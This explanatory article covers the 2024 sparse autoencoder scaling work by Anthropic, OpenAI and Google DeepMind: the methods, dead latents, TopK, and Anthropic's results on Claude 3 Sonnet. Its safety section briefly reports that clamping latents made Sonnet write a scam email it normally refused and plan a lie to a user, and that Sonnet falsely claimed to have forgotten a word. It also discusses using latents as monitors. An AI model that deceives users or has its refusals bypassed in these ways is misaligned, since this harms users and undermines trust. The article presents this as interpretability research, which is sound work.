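# The 2024 sparse autoencoder scaling results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: parallel work, credit and access

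## What sparse autoencoders do, and the sequence of releases in 2023 and 2024

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can examine one at a time. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Between April and August 2024, three developers of leading language models took it from small research models to much larger ones. Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Google DeepMind published two papers on training methods, then released a large collection of trained sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. All three companies worked from a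 design that two research groups had tried on small models in the autumn of 2023.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. This list is called an activation, and its length is its number of dimensions. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but most neurons do not stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its activity alone does not show which of these is present. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

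The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as the presence of more features than dimensions. A feature here is a concept that the model supposedly represents. Each feature is assumed to have its own direction in the space of activations, and a token's activation is assumed to be the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more at nearly right angles. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere, so the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of several others. A network can tolerate this if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that would interfere seldom occur together.

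Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of 20 artificial features, each of them zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then compressed each list into 5 dimensions and trained the network to recover the original. A linear network kept the 5 most important features and lost the rest. A network with one non-linear step at the end did the same when the features were rarely zero. When the features were zero more often, it started to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that how far this carries over to real networks is "very unclear".

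The same conditions appear in later theoretical work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning, holds that superposition works when features are sparse and some interference is tolerable, so rare features are the most natural candidates. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. Individual neurons are unreadable because features so outnumber them, but a decomposition method can exploit the fact that few features are active at once.

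### The basic sparse autoencoder

If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, the task is to find that set. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and it is older than language models. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* illustrates the hoped-for result with an imagined model that wrote "prince" because its activation was 2 parts "royal", half a part "male" and 3 parts "young".

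A sparse autoencoder looks for such recipes in two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list of numbers, the latents $f$. Each latent is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a constant, passed through a function called ReLU that replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then gives each latent a direction of its own, multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results to obtain a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, who took the design over from Bricken and colleagues:

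$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ over a large sample of activations so as to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Researchers want a low L0, which is the average number of latents active on a token. But a count changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training, and researchers use the L1 penalty as a substitute.

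An example small enough to work by hand has 2-dimensional activations and an autoencoder of width 4, meaning it has 4 latents. The four concepts are those of the polysemantic neuron above, and each has strength 5 when present. Both entries of $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are zero, and every entry of $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is −20. A token from an HTTP request then has the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

| Concept | Decoder direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum for (3, 4), minus 20 | Latent after ReLU |
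|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | −5 | 0 |
| English dialogue | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| Korean text | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−4, 3) | −20 | 0 |

One latent is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. The latents separate dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. The second neuron alone would do this poorly because it is active for all three, with values of 5, 4 and 3 respectively.

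The example also shows what the penalty is for. The activation (3, 4) can be described equally well as 3 parts citations and 4 parts dialogue. With $\lambda$ = 1, the penalty for that description is 3 + 4 = 7, while the penalty for the single HTTP latent is 5, so training pushes the autoencoder towards using the single latent. The method also needs sparse features, because two dimensions can represent four concepts only if the concepts nearly always occur one at a time. If citations and dialogue do occur together, the activation is (5, 5), but the HTTP latent rises to 15 alongside the two correct latents, and the decoder returns (14, 17).

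Halving every latent while doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each direction at 1.

None of this proves that language models store concepts as directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the method's usefulness does not depend on the superposition hypothesis, because a faithful and readable decomposition would help researchers even if some of the model's computation took another form.

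### Shrinkage and dead latents

The L1 penalty also introduces an error, because it grows with the size of a latent and does not depend only on whether the latent is active. In the HTTP token example, if the direction is held fixed and the latent has the value $a$, the loss is $(5 - a)^2 + a$, which is smallest at $a = 4.5$. The autoencoder therefore returns (2.7, 3.6) instead of the correct (3, 4), an error called shrinkage. For a concept of strength $g$, the best value is $g - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, so weak concepts lose a larger share of their strength. With $\lambda = 1$, as in this example, a concept of strength 1 gives a latent of 0.5, and one of strength 0.4 gives a latent of zero.

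Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out this arithmetic and measured the effect on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the rebuilt activations averaged less than 90% of the length of the originals. Retraining the decoder without the penalty undid about a quarter of the damage that the autoencoders did to the model's predictions, so shrinkage caused part of the damage, but much of it had other causes.

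The second difficulty comes from ReLU. Where its output is zero, its slope is also zero, so a latent whose weighted sum is negative on every input receives no correction during training and stays inactive. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of latents were dead. The proportion tends to rise with width, so an autoencoder with a million latents may use only a few hundred thousand of them while still requiring the computation for all million.

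Bricken and colleagues used a remedy they called resampling. At four points in training, they reinitialized each latent that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps, using an input that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. This helped but caused sudden spikes in the loss, and they expected better procedures to follow.

### From 2021 to the two papers of autumn 2023

Researchers applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, before anyone had linked the method to superposition in those networks. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) at Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of the language model BERT. One of its directions picked out the word "left" in the sense of departing, and by the fourth layer it separated that sense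 from the others almost completely. They used an iterative algorithm rather than an encoder to find which directions made up each activation, and in what amounts. The algorithm had to start again for every activation, which is slow for billions of them.

A method that needed less computation came in December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*. In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, then trained a plain autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty. To their "slight surprise", it recovered those directions. They had thought it might find others that also gave a low loss. Results on a real six-layer transformer looked different enough from the artificial ones that they withheld judgement. They published the unfinished work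 immediately so that others could start. They thanked Trenton Bricken, among others, for comments, and a replication posted in 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, records that Bricken had repeated the result at Anthropic.

Two full papers followed within weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, came out in September 2023. They listed affiliations with the research collective EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Bricken and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published their paper on 4 October.

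Both papers used the same loss but differed in nearly everything else. Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied existing models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Their encoder and decoder shared one matrix, which halved the memory needed. One of their main experiments used about 7 million activations. Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer transformer and decomposed the outputs of its 512 neurons. They used separate encoder and decoder matrices, resampled dead latents, trained on 8 billion activations and tried autoencoder widths from 512 to 131,072.

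The two papers also presented different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each latent, then use it to predict when the latent would activate. Latents scored better than neurons and directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. They also showed that editing a few latents changed the model's behaviour on a test task more precisely than editing the same number of principal components. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers trained with different random seeds. The typical latent in one had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the latents are not just an accident of one training run.

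The two groups reached the same result at about the same time, but their work was not fully independent. Both built on *Toy Models of Superposition* and the work at Conjecture, and Bricken and colleagues thank four of the other paper's five authors for comments on their own paper. They describe the other work as a parallel investigation and credit Sharkey's group with settling on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

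The work described so far used models that were tiny by commercial standards. Pythia-410M has 410 million parameters, and Anthropic's transformer had one layer. Bricken and colleagues called applying the method to frontier models one of the most important questions ahead. In their example, an autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons has a hundred latents per neuron, or a million in total. Each latent has 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, so the autoencoder needs about 20 billion parameters for that single layer. They thought that training it might be more expensive than training the model it was meant to explain.

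It was also unclear how many latents would be enough. In "Towards Monosemanticity", published by Anthropic in October 2023, an autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. The paper called for scaling laws, formulas that would predict how the results change with size and computing power, and said that much of the field now depended on an engineering problem of a kind that frontier laboratories are good at. Anyone who read it could see what to try next, but only a few companies could try it on a frontier model.

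### The releases of April to August 2024

The first of the 2024 papers came from Google DeepMind in April. It proposed Gated sparse autoencoders as a fix for shrinkage and tested them on models of up to 7 billion parameters. On 21 May Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), whose introduction describes the question of large models as "left hanging" by the earlier work. Cunningham had joined the Anthropic team by then and was one of the paper's writers. On 6 June OpenAI released the paper by Gao and colleagues with an announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024). Google DeepMind presented a second training method in July, in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), and announced the open collection on 31 July, in *Gemma Scope* (2024). The paper on the collection appeared in August, and AI Search, an index of AI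 papers, dates it to the 12th in its entry *Gemma Scope* (2024).

| Date (2024) | Company | Publication | Language models studied | Days after 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Google DeepMind | Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | A one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | (before) |
| 21 May | Anthropic | *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 |
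| 6 June | OpenAI | *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-2 small | 16 |
| July | Google DeepMind | JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | (day not given) |
| 31 July; paper in August | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | 71 |

OpenAI's paper came out 16 days after Anthropic's, and Gemma Scope came out 71 days after Anthropic's. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, called it "a similar result" to the one Anthropic had announced a few weeks before. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names Anthropic and OpenAI together as the first to apply the method to their latest proprietary models, and places Google DeepMind among those who followed. That order fits the date of Gemma Scope, but it fits less well with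 Google DeepMind's own April paper, which came out before both Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

The sequence raises three questions. What do the close release dates show about the companies' work before publication, and did they reach their results independently? How much did each release add, given the others? Did the open releases, chiefly Gemma Scope but also OpenAI's code and GPT-2 autoencoders, change who could do this kind of research?

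## Anthropic's sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

The two papers of autumn 2023 did not show whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. They studied the fine-tuned version released on 4 March 2024, which customers were still using when the paper came out on 21 May. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

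### Three autoencoders on one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders of different widths on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so a concept spread across several layers is more likely to appear there as a whole. The training data resembled the text used to train Sonnet, but included no images or chat-format conversations.

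They rescaled the activations so that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, then minimised this loss, averaged over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert_2$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert_2$ is the length of its decoder direction. Like the fixed lengths that Bricken and colleagues used, this factor stops the autoencoder from lowering its penalty by shrinking latents and lengthening their directions, but it lets the lengths change during training. The HTTP latent from the worked example has a value of 5 and a direction of length 1, so with $\lambda$ = 1 it adds 5 × 1 = 5 to the loss. If its value halves and the length of its direction doubles, it still adds 2.5 × 2 = 5.

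The penalty still grows with the strength of a concept, so shrinkage remains, and Templeton and colleagues thought it did significant harm. They had tried a tanh penalty, which levels off for large values, but it made the latents less interpretable for reasons they could not identify. Anthropic returned to the idea in its *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, which describes a method that combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU, an activation function from Google DeepMind's 2024 work.

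| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest autoencoder is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has about 11 times as many live latents. OpenAI's June paper reported a lower share of dead latents in an autoencoder with 16 million latents.

In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations in Sonnet's middle layer. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared the figure of 300 with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents for most models. Joseph Bloom, who had built open sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, replied that the right number might depend on the size of the model or the length of the text, and that nobody had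 shown that a lower number was better.

### Scaling laws and the April recipe

Templeton and colleagues had no direct way to measure how good a set of latents was. They used the training loss as a proxy, with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, because low-loss autoencoders had tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. They wrote that they had "little confidence" that this was the best choice.

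A single number to minimise let them plan large runs from small ones, as developers do with language models. The computation $C$ that a run needs is proportional to its width $F$ multiplied by its number of training steps $S$, so the same budget can pay for a wide autoencoder with short training or a narrow one with long training. They ran many combinations and recorded the best one at each budget. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in $C$, and the best width and number of steps both rose as power laws:

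$$F^{*} \propto C^{a}, \qquad S^{*} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponents must add up to 1 because $C$ is proportional to $F \times S$. Templeton and colleagues found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so $a$ is larger than $b$. If $a$ were 0.6, for example, multiplying the budget by 100 would multiply the best width by about 16 and the best number of steps by about 6. They used the fitted trends to choose the number of steps for the run with 34 million latents. The best learning rate also fell as a power law, and they extrapolated it to choose rates for the larger runs.

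Much of this was already public. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April, a collection of informal notes, had given the same loss with its length-weighted penalty, which its authors considered their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. It also listed the settings another group would need to repeat the training, including the batch size and learning-rate schedule. A separate note applied the scaling analysis to the residual stream of a four-layer transformer and recommended that other groups do the same, but warned that the link between loss and usefulness might break down at sufficient scale.

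The April results looked better than those on Sonnet. In one run on the four-layer model, with 131,072 latents and the same $\lambda$ of 5, about 33 latents were active per token and the normalised error was 0.163, so the autoencoder explained roughly 84% of the variance. Anthropic reported that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so it had dropped the resampling it used in 2023. It also said that widths in the "single digit millions" had caused no trouble, but on Sonnet a width of 4 million left 35% of latents dead. These reports are hard to reconcile unless the April figure came mainly from smaller models, as the published results did.

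Anthropic already knew about the problem. The February edition, also titled *Circuits Updates* (2024), had a note on latents that die in very wide autoencoders, and the April recipe listed the weights' starting values as a likely weakness at large widths. By January 2025 the team had changed those values and added a small penalty on inactive latents, which gives them a correction that they don't get through ReLU.

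Readers of the April notes therefore had the method before the May paper appeared. Burget found few innovations in the paper and described it as mostly existing techniques at a larger scale, though he thought it was good news that they had worked. To reach that scale, Anthropic's researchers split each autoencoder across several chips and built a system to shuffle very large sets of stored activations. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, its summary for general readers, Anthropic credited the expertise it had gained from training Claude and described the result as the first detailed look inside a modern, production-grade language model.

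### What the latents respond to

Most of the May paper concerns what the latents mean. Templeton and colleagues first tested specificity, which they define as whether a concept is present when its supposed latent is active. They chose four latents with simple interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure such as tunnels and ferries. For each latent, Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, scored about 1,000 passages on which the latent was active, from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the concept cleanly matches the highlighted text).

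The strongest activations all scored as highly consistent with the interpretation, but scores fell as activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online soon afterwards, pointed out that weak activations are by far the most common. From the published graph, it estimated that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits fewer than 10% of the tokens that activate the latent, and that the typical one scores as irrelevant. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of naming a latent after its strongest activations, but a weaker defence of using it as an alarm. As the critique notes, a monitor that reacts whenever the "code error" latent is active would raise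 many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

The four latents were not a representative sample, so Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. They also checked whether the latents just copied neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest autoencoder, no earlier neuron correlated with the latent above 0.3. The critic thought 0.3 was surprisingly high, since correlations in simulated random data never reached 0.02. The two readings are compatible, because latents can be related to neurons without duplicating them.

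Some latents responded to the same concept across languages or in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, the bridge latent had the highest average activation in every example. It was also active on pictures of the bridge. A latent for backdoors in computer code responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

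These examples show breadth, but not how often a latent misses its concept. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to measure this, since it would require an unbiased collection of texts about each concept.

### Clamping and Golden Gate Claude

A latent could track a concept without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They set one latent to a fixed value, rebuilt the activation with that change, added the error back unaltered, and ran the later layers as usual. They did this at every token and called it clamping.

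When Anthropic clamped the bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The same week, Anthropic gave the public access to a version with the bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company stressed that it had neither added instructions to the prompt nor retrained the model. Willison (2024) preserved one of the model's recipes, which included wiping away any fog and pouring warm chocolate over the bridge, and noted that the demonstration disappeared after about 24 hours.

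One latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, Sonnet produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. Another latent was active on functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. When the researchers clamped this latent to a high value, Sonnet reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3.

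To steer Sonnet's output, Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a latent to values well outside its normal range. They suspected this was because several related latents are normally active together, while they changed only one. The experiments therefore show that a latent's direction can push Sonnet's output towards a concept, but they are weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

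Templeton and colleagues also set latents to zero while Sonnet processed ordinary text. In one example, Sonnet had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose removal most reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. These are plausible intermediate steps, and activation strength alone would not have revealed them all, since the Lakers latent ranked only 70th by that measure. The researchers described the example as "somewhat cherry-picked", and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

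### Rare concepts need wide autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues also compared the three widths to see how many latents would be enough. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The larger two also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

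Whether an autoencoder had a latent for a concept depended largely on how often the concept appears in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. An autoencoder with $N$ live latents had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below $1/N$. The largest had about 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of including a concept that appears roughly once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, if none of its 34 million latents had been dead, it would have had the same chance of including concepts almost three times as rare.

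To have a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder would need about a billion live latents. If 65% were dead, as in the largest run, it would need nearly 3 billion in total. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of latents, and that finding all of them in every layer would take more computation than it took to train Sonnet. An autoencoder may still capture a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

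### The safety-relevant latents

Anthropic presents interpretability as a way to make AI models safer, so Templeton and colleagues searched for latents relevant to safety. They found latents for security flaws in code, racist and sexist language, flattery, deception, power-seeking, and biological weapons. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking a stranger for money, but it wrote one when they clamped a latent for scam emails. When they clamped a latent for secrecy to a high value, Sonnet used a scratchpad, where it could write out its reasoning, to plan a lie to the user.

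In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word remains in its input. Sonnet falsely replied that it had. When they increased the activation of a latent associated with inner conflict, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Increasing a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of latents for concepts such as betrayal and lying. A model trained on many stories about betrayal will represent betrayal, and it can represent lying without telling lies. They considered it more important to learn when these latents become active. They wrote that their paper "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

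In a small test, Templeton and colleagues compared clamping latents with a simpler technique, which finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on a few contrary examples from the average on a few examples of the concept. The test covered seven cases, all ones where clamping a latent had already worked. The simpler technique worked about as well in two and failed in five. They accepted that with more data it might do as well or better. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the lack of a stronger test against other methods.

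In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic described the earlier steering experiments as qualitative and introduced a quantitative study of social bias. According to *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), that study found that steering made Sonnet show fewer social biases but also perform worse.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic did not release the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet or of the three autoencoders. The paper also omits the model's size, leaves the units off some plots and uses a simplified tokenizer. Templeton and colleagues attributed these choices to Sonnet being proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". Publishing the autoencoders would have revealed the number of dimensions in Sonnet's residual stream, which the paper also omits, because each decoder direction has one entry per dimension.

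Readers could look through examples of text that activated particular latents, but could not run the autoencoders on their own text. One critic had to guess the size of the residual stream and estimated at most 30,000 dimensions, which would give even the smallest autoencoder more than 30 latents per dimension. The critic also took 22 safety-relevant latents from the smallest autoencoder and looked for counterparts in the paper's list for the largest, but found only 7. A commenter replied that the list was probably not exhaustive and expected more counterparts to turn up, but said nobody could check without Anthropic's help.

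Anthropic published the paper on its own research site, and it appeared on arXiv, the preprint server most of the field uses, only in May 2026. Its arXiv date is therefore almost two years later than that of OpenAI's paper, although Anthropic's paper came out first.

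## OpenAI's sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, June 2024

In Anthropic's largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were dead by the end of training, and the L1 penalty shrank the values of the rest. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed both problems in a paper published 16 days after Anthropic's. They dropped the penalty, adopted two remedies for dead latents, and trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of its latents were dead. They also fitted scaling laws and, because low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful latents, proposed four measures of quality.

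OpenAI took activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, later than the halfway point Anthropic had used in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected a late layer to contain many features, but avoided the very end, where a model specialises in predicting the next token. For experiments needing less compute, they used GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They centred each activation and scaled it to a length of 1. Their normalised error is the squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than ignoring the input.

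### Keeping the k largest latents

The central idea was more than ten years old. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the $k$ most active units of an autoencoder's hidden layer. This method classified images from two standard collections better than several other methods of the time. Gabriel Goh, one of the OpenAI paper's nine authors, suggested the method for the project.

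Gao and colleagues call the operation TopK. The encoder subtracts a constant vector from the activation and computes one weighted sum per latent. TopK keeps the $k$ largest sums and replaces all the others with zero. The decoder works as in the basic design:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

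The loss is now the reconstruction error alone. Take the earlier example of an HTTP request with the activation (3, 4), and suppose that each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, the constant vector is zero, and $k$ = 1. The weighted sums for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean are 3, 4, 5 and 0. TopK keeps the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With the L1 penalty, the best value for the same latent was 4.5, because the penalty increased with the latent's value. TopK has no such penalty, so it does not cause shrinkage.

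To check this on trained autoencoders, they recorded which latents were active, held the decoder fixed, and searched for the values of those latents that gave the best reconstruction. The best values tended to be larger than the encoder's own for autoencoders with the L1 penalty, but were larger about as often as smaller for TopK autoencoders.

TopK also lets a researcher choose L0 directly. Setting $k$ = 32 gives 32 active latents on every token, which makes it easier to compare autoencoders at equal sparsity. With the L1 penalty, the researcher has to pick $\lambda$ and train the autoencoder before learning how many latents are active on an average token. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still recommend TopK where computing power is limited, because there is no $\lambda$ to tune. They give 32 to 150 as the usual range for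 $k$.

Nobody knew which $k$ would make latents most interpretable, so it would be convenient to train one autoencoder and change $k$ afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improved for values slightly above the $k$ used in training, then became substantially worse at higher values. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with $4k$ latents and given one-eighth of the weight, fixed the problem but slightly worsened the results at the original $k$. On the forum LessWrong, Gao and colleagues therefore recommended training a separate autoencoder for each $k$.

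### Two remedies for dead latents

TopK alone does not prevent dead latents. A latent whose weighted sum never ranks among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to the output, so training does not change it.

Gao and colleagues first changed the starting weights. They gave the decoder random directions and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose, so each latent's encoder weights start parallel to its decoder direction. Each latent therefore initially responds most strongly to activations that it can help reconstruct. The two sets of weights can then diverge during training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had kept them identical throughout. Anthropic's April notes had described the same starting point, and OpenAI's paper cites them as concurrent work.

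They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which gives dead latents a task of their own. For each activation, the training program computes the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the ordinary latents. It then selects the dead latents with the largest weighted sums, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

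In the two-dimensional example, if citations and dialogue occur together, the activation is (5, 5). The weighted sums are 5, 5, 7 and −1, so with $k$ = 1 TopK keeps only the HTTP latent, at 7. The decoder returns (4.2, 5.6), which leaves an error of (0.8, −0.6). AuxK pushes a dead latent towards that direction, where it can supply what the live latents miss. The auxiliary task has a weight of 1/32, which keeps it from dominating training. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute, because the encoder has already computed all the weighted sums. The method resembles Anthropic's "ghost grads" of January 2024, which also trained dead latents on the remaining error.

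The worst case, 90% dead latents, occurred in an experiment on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, $k$ = 32 and neither remedy. With one or both remedies, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. The 7% figure comes from the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million latents, so the two percentages are not a before-and-after comparison on the same model. They still show that the remedies worked at a width where dead latents had been a serious problem. The GPT-4 autoencoder had about 15 million live latents, compared with about 12 million in Anthropic's autoencoder, which was twice as wide.

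Training at that width also required faster software. A simple implementation could have been ten times slower at the largest widths. Almost all latents are zero on any given token, so Gao and colleagues wrote routines that skip most multiplications by zero, which in theory makes training up to six times as efficient. They split the largest autoencoder into 512 parts, which exchanged their highest values to find the $k$ largest latents overall. They also processed 131,072 tokens per training step, compared with the 2,048 or 4,096 typical of earlier work.

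On LessWrong, Gao and colleagues said they had tested alternatives extensively at small scale and worked out how to adjust the settings for larger widths before the big run. They hoped the recipe would let researchers reach the limits of sparse autoencoders sooner, with less doubt about whether poor training caused those limits.

### Training to a budget or to convergence

Gao and colleagues studied two ways of deciding how long to train. The first, Anthropic's approach, finds the width and length of training that give the lowest error, $L(C)$, for a fixed amount of computation $C$, though Anthropic's loss also included the sparsity penalty. The second fixes the width and trains until the error almost stops improving, however much computation that takes. The resulting error, $L(N)$, approximates the best reconstruction that the training method can reach with $N$ latents.

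For $L(C)$, the conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues gives this formula, with $C$ measured as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

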